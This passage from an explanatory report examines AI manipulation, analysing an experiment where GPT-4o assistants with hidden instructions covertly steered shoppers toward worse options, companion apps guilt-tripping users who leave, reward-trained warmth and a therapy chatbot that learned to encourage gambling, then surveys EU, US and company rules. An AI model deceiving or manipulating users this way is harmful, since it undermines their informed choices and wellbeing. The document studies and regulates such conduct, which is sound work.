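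"Harmful" here means that the researchers judged an option to be worse. Nobody bought anything or acted on the advice. Some of the judgements are also debatable. In the fitness tracker problem, the user has an iPhone and a $150 budget. The "best" tracker costs $140 but works best with Android phones, while a $160 tracker that pairs easily with both iPhones and Android phones counts as harmful because it is over budget. In a problem about poor self-image, distracting oneself with friends, games or television counts as harmful avoidance, while the best option includes learning how to improve one's body shape.

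These doubts apply more to the size of the harm than to the comparison between assistants, because everyone given the same type of problem saw the same options. The hidden instructions clearly changed what people preferred. The groups had only about 40 people each, but the gaps between them are large and remained when the researchers accounted for each person making three decisions.

A bad outcome also doesn't prove manipulation. In the neutral group, 28.3% of shopping decisions got worse, by the researchers' measure, after a conversation with an assistant that was meant to help. Researchers couldn't tell from the outcomes alone which people had talked to a manipulative assistant.

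Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, since the list of tactics made little difference. But the second assistant's prompt also told it to steer people away from the best choice and hide what it was doing. GPT-4o probably knew enough about persuasion to do that without a list. The experiment can't show that a model with only a commercial incentive would behave the same way.

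### Four harder cases

Sabour and colleagues' second assistant would be manipulative under all three definitions. The definitions differ more on things chatbots and apps do in ordinary use.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Falling short of ideals (Noggle, 1996) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives 25 true facts, all on one side | Possibly, if it hides that it is taking a side | Yes, if someone wants to leave a lopsided impression | Depends on whether the person can weigh them |
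| An app reminds a user to take medication, as the user asked | No | No | No |
| A companion makes a departing user feel guilty | Doubtful, since the user can see the guilt trip | Yes, if someone meant it to cause undeserved guilt | Yes |
| A chatbot is warmer because warm replies earned hearts | Possibly, if the warmth exploits a weakness | No, unless someone meant it to mislead | Only if warmth takes the place of reasons |

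The medication reminder is the easy case. It works with hardly any reflection when it arrives, but the user already thought about it when they set it up. But if the app began mentioning the user's grandchildren because this makes people take their pills more often, it would be influencing the user in a way they never asked for.

The definitions differ most clearly on the companion's guilt trip. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could point to the company's commercial motive, which the user may not know about. But a user who knows about it could still feel bad about leaving. When De Freitas and colleagues tested such messages, guilt did not explain why people stayed. The messages could still be manipulative, because an attempt to manipulate can fail.

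The warmer tone is hard to classify as manipulation because little about it is deliberate. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the incentive is clear, since Meta's training rewarded replies that were likely to get hearts, but intent is doubtful. Most users also wouldn't know why the chatbot had become so cheerful. The warmth is no worse than good manners if it only makes a correct answer more pleasant to read, but it can harm users if it makes them trust answers they would otherwise have questioned, because their trust should depend on the reasons for an answer.

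El-Sayed and colleagues see some risk in all such rapport. They assume that AI systems have no feelings, so warmth that suggests otherwise can always mislead. A user who knows they are talking to a machine may not infer feelings from a friendly reply, though one who has confided in it for months might.

### Too many true facts

Giving people many facts looks like rational persuasion, since each fact is a reason they could in principle assess, but they may not have time to do so. With the information prompt, the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' third political experiment made roughly one factual claim every 25 seconds, including the time people spent typing. Few people could check even a handful of claims at that speed, and some may simply have been impressed by the number of them.

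El-Sayed and colleagues count even a sound argument as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion if it is made in a language or in technical terms that the listener can't follow. They don't discuss information overload, but a person with too many facts to assess is in much the same position as one who can't understand them.

A one-sided selection of facts can mislead too, as it did in the conspiracy experiments, but much depends on whether the person knows it is one-sided. Suppose there are 20 good facts in favour of a new tax and 20 against it, and a chatbot gives only the first 20. A user who takes this for a fair summary will think the case is overwhelming, while one who knows the chatbot is arguing for a side can ask about the other 20. In the political experiments the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, which made it harder for users to know they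 were hearing only one side.

True claims can bypass judgement, but it is unclear how often they did in these experiments. If people were only counting claims, false ones should have worked as well as true ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether they did. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the coached debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. This might be because people were less overwhelmed, or because they were given fewer good reasons.

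A better test would give everyone the same true facts but let half the participants read at their own pace, look things up and answer a day later. If the effect disappeared for that half, it probably depended on speed. An encyclopedia contains far more facts than any chat, but its readers decide what to look up and when to stop.

### Disclosure and later approval

If manipulation has to be hidden, disclosing it should end it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. By that definition, a companion app could beg its users not to leave without manipulating them, as long as it added that its makers want them to stay. By Sunstein's definition, the plea could be as manipulative as before, because knowing the motive doesn't necessarily give users more opportunity to think.

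Measuring whether disclosure weakens an effect doesn't settle the question either. Warnings had no clear effect when Costello and colleagues' AI argued against conspiracy theories or when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot promoted sponsored books. The first result is reassuring, because good reasons should still persuade people who have been warned. The second is less reassuring, because the chatbot had been disparaging the other books and the label didn't tell readers how. Interpreting an effect that persists despite disclosure therefore requires knowing what the model said.

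Another idea, suggested by Carroll and colleagues, is to let users decide by asking them in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. This works well for influence that people welcome. Someone who asks an app to get them to study more mathematics has agreed to be influenced, so it would be odd to protect them from it.

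Approval is weaker evidence when people don't know how they were influenced. In Sabour and colleagues' shopping problems, 87% of people with the second assistant and 79% of those with the third called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Only 13% and 29%, respectively, mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though more may have suspected one, since nobody asked them about it directly. Influence can also change the standards people use to judge it. For example, someone used to flattery may rate an honest assistant as cold.

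It would be fairer to explain what the system did and why before asking users whether they approve, much as Salvi and colleagues let readers reconsider their choice once they knew which books had sponsors. Even informed approval doesn't rule out manipulation. Sunstein's *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to critics, treats what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified as separate questions, and later approval mainly helps answer the last. A patient may rightly be glad that an app shamed them into taking their pills, but the app still manipulated them.

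## How laws and company rules treat manipulation

Lawmakers don't need to settle the philosophical definition of manipulation, because they mostly ban influence only when it also meets another condition, such as causing serious harm, containing a false claim or targeting a child. Whether a message is legal can therefore depend on which user receives it.

Suppose a company trains the model in its companion app with a reward whenever a user keeps writing or comes back the next day. The model learns to answer goodbyes with lines such as "You always leave when I need you." No one at the company asked for this behaviour or tested for it.

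### The EU's two bans

The EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), which applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
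4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the second condition with exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also drops the requirement to show that people were less able to make an informed decision.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, apply the ban even if no human intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to require human intent. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which learned to encourage gambling, closely fits that description. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

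The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so an AI companion's open guilt trip could count. But loneliness is not a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. A regulator would have to bring a case about lonely adults under Article 5(1)(a).

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission says the ban could cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour. It places outside the ban a companion app that uses a human-like design to increase engagement without creating unhealthy dependence. The ban may or may not cover an app that pressures users to stay whenever they say goodbye, depending on what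 happens to them afterwards.

### What counts as lawful persuasion

According to the guidelines, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people judge it for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A company is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but manipulating them if it secretly detects their mood to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Consent can make even subliminal techniques acceptable, for example in an app that openly uses them to teach a language.

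The Commission also writes that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, but most advertising doesn't do this. A salesperson who recommends a sofa to earn a sales commission may give excellent reasons without sharing the customer's interests. Such influence is still legal under the AI Act unless it meets all four conditions. The assistant in Velez and colleagues' experiment hid its aims, but its average effect was tiny and would be hard to call a material distortion of behaviour, let alone a significant harm.

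### Enforcement so far

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists both, along with a new ban added by an amendment. The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and concerns sexual images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

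No regulator appears to have announced a fine under either manipulation ban. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and many were slow to start. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The deadline was August 2025. The guidelines also recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Courts may disagree, since the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

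European regulators have used other laws against companion apps. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika €5 million in a case about personal data rather than manipulation, partly because the company had failed to check users' ages.

### When the harm is smaller

In EU consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't. The harm doesn't have to be significant. If the sofa shop's chatbot falsely claims that the price goes up tomorrow, that is unfair even if the customer loses only a few euros, because the directive specifically lists false time limits as unfair. Accurate information can also count as misleading if the way a company presents it distorts the consumer's decision.

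The directive could also cover the companion app, because the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service as a protected decision. A regulator could argue that the guilt trip is aggressive because it exerts undue influence on people who want to leave. The regulator would still have to show that the pressure significantly impaired the freedom of choice of an average consumer, or of an average member of a vulnerable group the company could have foreseen affecting. But the directive doesn't cover political persuasion, since it protects people only as consumers.

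### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's bans. Its main consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a general law against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

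Deception would be easier to prove if the companion claimed that it would be deleted unless the user stayed. "You always leave when I need you" would be harder to prove deceptive because few users would take it as a factual claim, although it implies that the app has needs. To prove that the message is unfair, the FTC would have to show an injury. Under its long-standing policy, emotional distress alone is not usually enough, and the company would reply that users can close the app. The case would be stronger if the companion pressured people to renew a subscription.

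The FTC has successfully challenged pressure of this kind in website design, where designers call such tricks "dark patterns". Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The same month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.ai, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. Those orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

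In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Nothing in these reports suggests that the investigation is about persuasion or retention, but it shows that the FTC can demand internal records before it accuses a company of anything.

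### State laws on companion chatbots

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, and must have a plan for responding to talk of suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). These duties do not stop a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult user to stay in the conversation.

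A second California law, Adam's Law, goes much further for users under 18. Its text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them
- expressing romantic interest or claiming to have emotions
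- flattering the child excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support.

By default, a session can last at most an hour and a child can chat for at most two hours a day. Push notifications are off, and so is memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers. Only a parent can change these settings.

Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it defines the chatbots it covers by whether they can sustain a relationship, whatever their makers designed them for. Customer service bots, such as the sofa shop's, are exempt.

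The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including a break reminder every three hours, but most of the new duties don't start until 1 July. On a plain reading, neither set of rules is in force for the six months in between, though the duties on disclosure and suicide continue.

New York's law has applied since November 2025. It requires a plan for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human (WSHU, 2025). In June 2026 the legislature passed a stricter bill for minors, which targets features that encourage emotional dependence. Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots* calls it a law, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that it still needed the governor's approval. The Oregon Legislature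 passed a 2026 bill that matches the companion in the example even more closely, because it requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating emotional dependence on a minor in ways that make it seem human.

The federal government may challenge some of these laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to fight state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. An executive order can't overrule state laws by itself, so companies have to comply with them unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

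### The companies' own rules

AI companies can ban influence that the law allows. The table compares rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between December 2024 and January 2026. The rules come from documents that describe how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and from the terms that customers must follow.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
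|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own | The model must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, even if a business customer asks it to manipulate users | Customers may not use its models to deceive people, for example through undisclosed impersonation |
| Engagement | Success means helping people do what they came for, not maximising time spent | The model should be engaging only as a trusted friend is, by being worth returning to | No specific rule in its general policy on prohibited uses |
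| Political persuasion | No campaigning or lobbying; the model may write general persuasive text but not manipulate particular people or groups | No deceptive political content or voter targeting; other political content is allowed | No misleading claims about democratic processes intended to deceive; no general ban on campaigning |

OpenAI's rule on engagement could still allow the problem in the example. In August 2025, the company rejected time spent as a goal but said it did look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People also return to a product because they feel guilty or dependent, and a count of return visits doesn't show why they came back.

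OpenAI and Google disagree more clearly about whether to count persuasion among AI's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks, originally rated each model's persuasiveness from low to critical. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

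In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company said the change built on its research into how AI manipulates people.

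Testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it, which investigations of misuse can't do. But Google's threshold is so high that a model could pressure thousands of companion users without reaching it. These rules may not apply to the company in the example anyway, because it would probably train an openly available model on its own retention data, as Chai did.

### Proving the case

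The next table shows what a regulator would have to prove about the companion app.

| Law | What the regulator must show | What it need not show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and likely significant harm | That anyone intended it |
| EU consumer law | Undue influence likely to change an average consumer's decision | Significant harm |
| FTC, deception | A misleading claim that matters to users' choices | That anyone intended to mislead |
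| FTC, unfairness | Substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | A false claim |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | No reasonable measures to stop the app from discouraging children's breaks | That a child came to harm, if a public prosecutor sues |

Under Adam's Law, a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore lead to a penalty of up to $50 million. A family that sues has to show actual harm.

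Training records could show where the behaviour came from. If the company kept copies of the model from several stages of training, an investigator could send each copy the same 1,000 goodbye messages. If the share of guilt-tripping replies rose from 3% to 40% during training, the company could hardly call the behaviour incidental. The reward definition would help explain the rise, particularly if it counted a polite farewell as a failure.

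The company's A/B tests would be the best evidence of a distorted decision. The AI Act's test is whether people did something they otherwise wouldn't have, and comparison with a control group shows this for users on average. The A/B tests would be weaker evidence of harm, because an average can hide a few badly affected users. To assess harm, a regulator would need usage and spending records for individual users, along with complaints and transcripts from people in distress.

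Internal messages and launch decisions would show whether the company could have foreseen the problem. A tester's warning about the companion's goodbyes would count against the company. OpenAI received similar warnings from testers, about a different problem, before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The risk of creating such evidence might make a company prefer not to test for pressure, but under the AI Act, failing to take precautions can count against it too.

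Companies may not have to keep all of this. Adam's Law requires them to keep the documents that an independent auditor needs, both while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. It doesn't specifically mention reward definitions or A/B tests. The first audits of existing chatbots aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million, which probably include most companion start-ups, are exempt until 2032.

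Without the company's records, a regulator could still test the app from outside, as De Freitas and colleagues did with six companion apps. These tests would show how often the app pressures people, which might be enough to start a case in California, where the dispute would be about the company's precautions. Under the AI Act, the regulator would also need evidence of significant harm.
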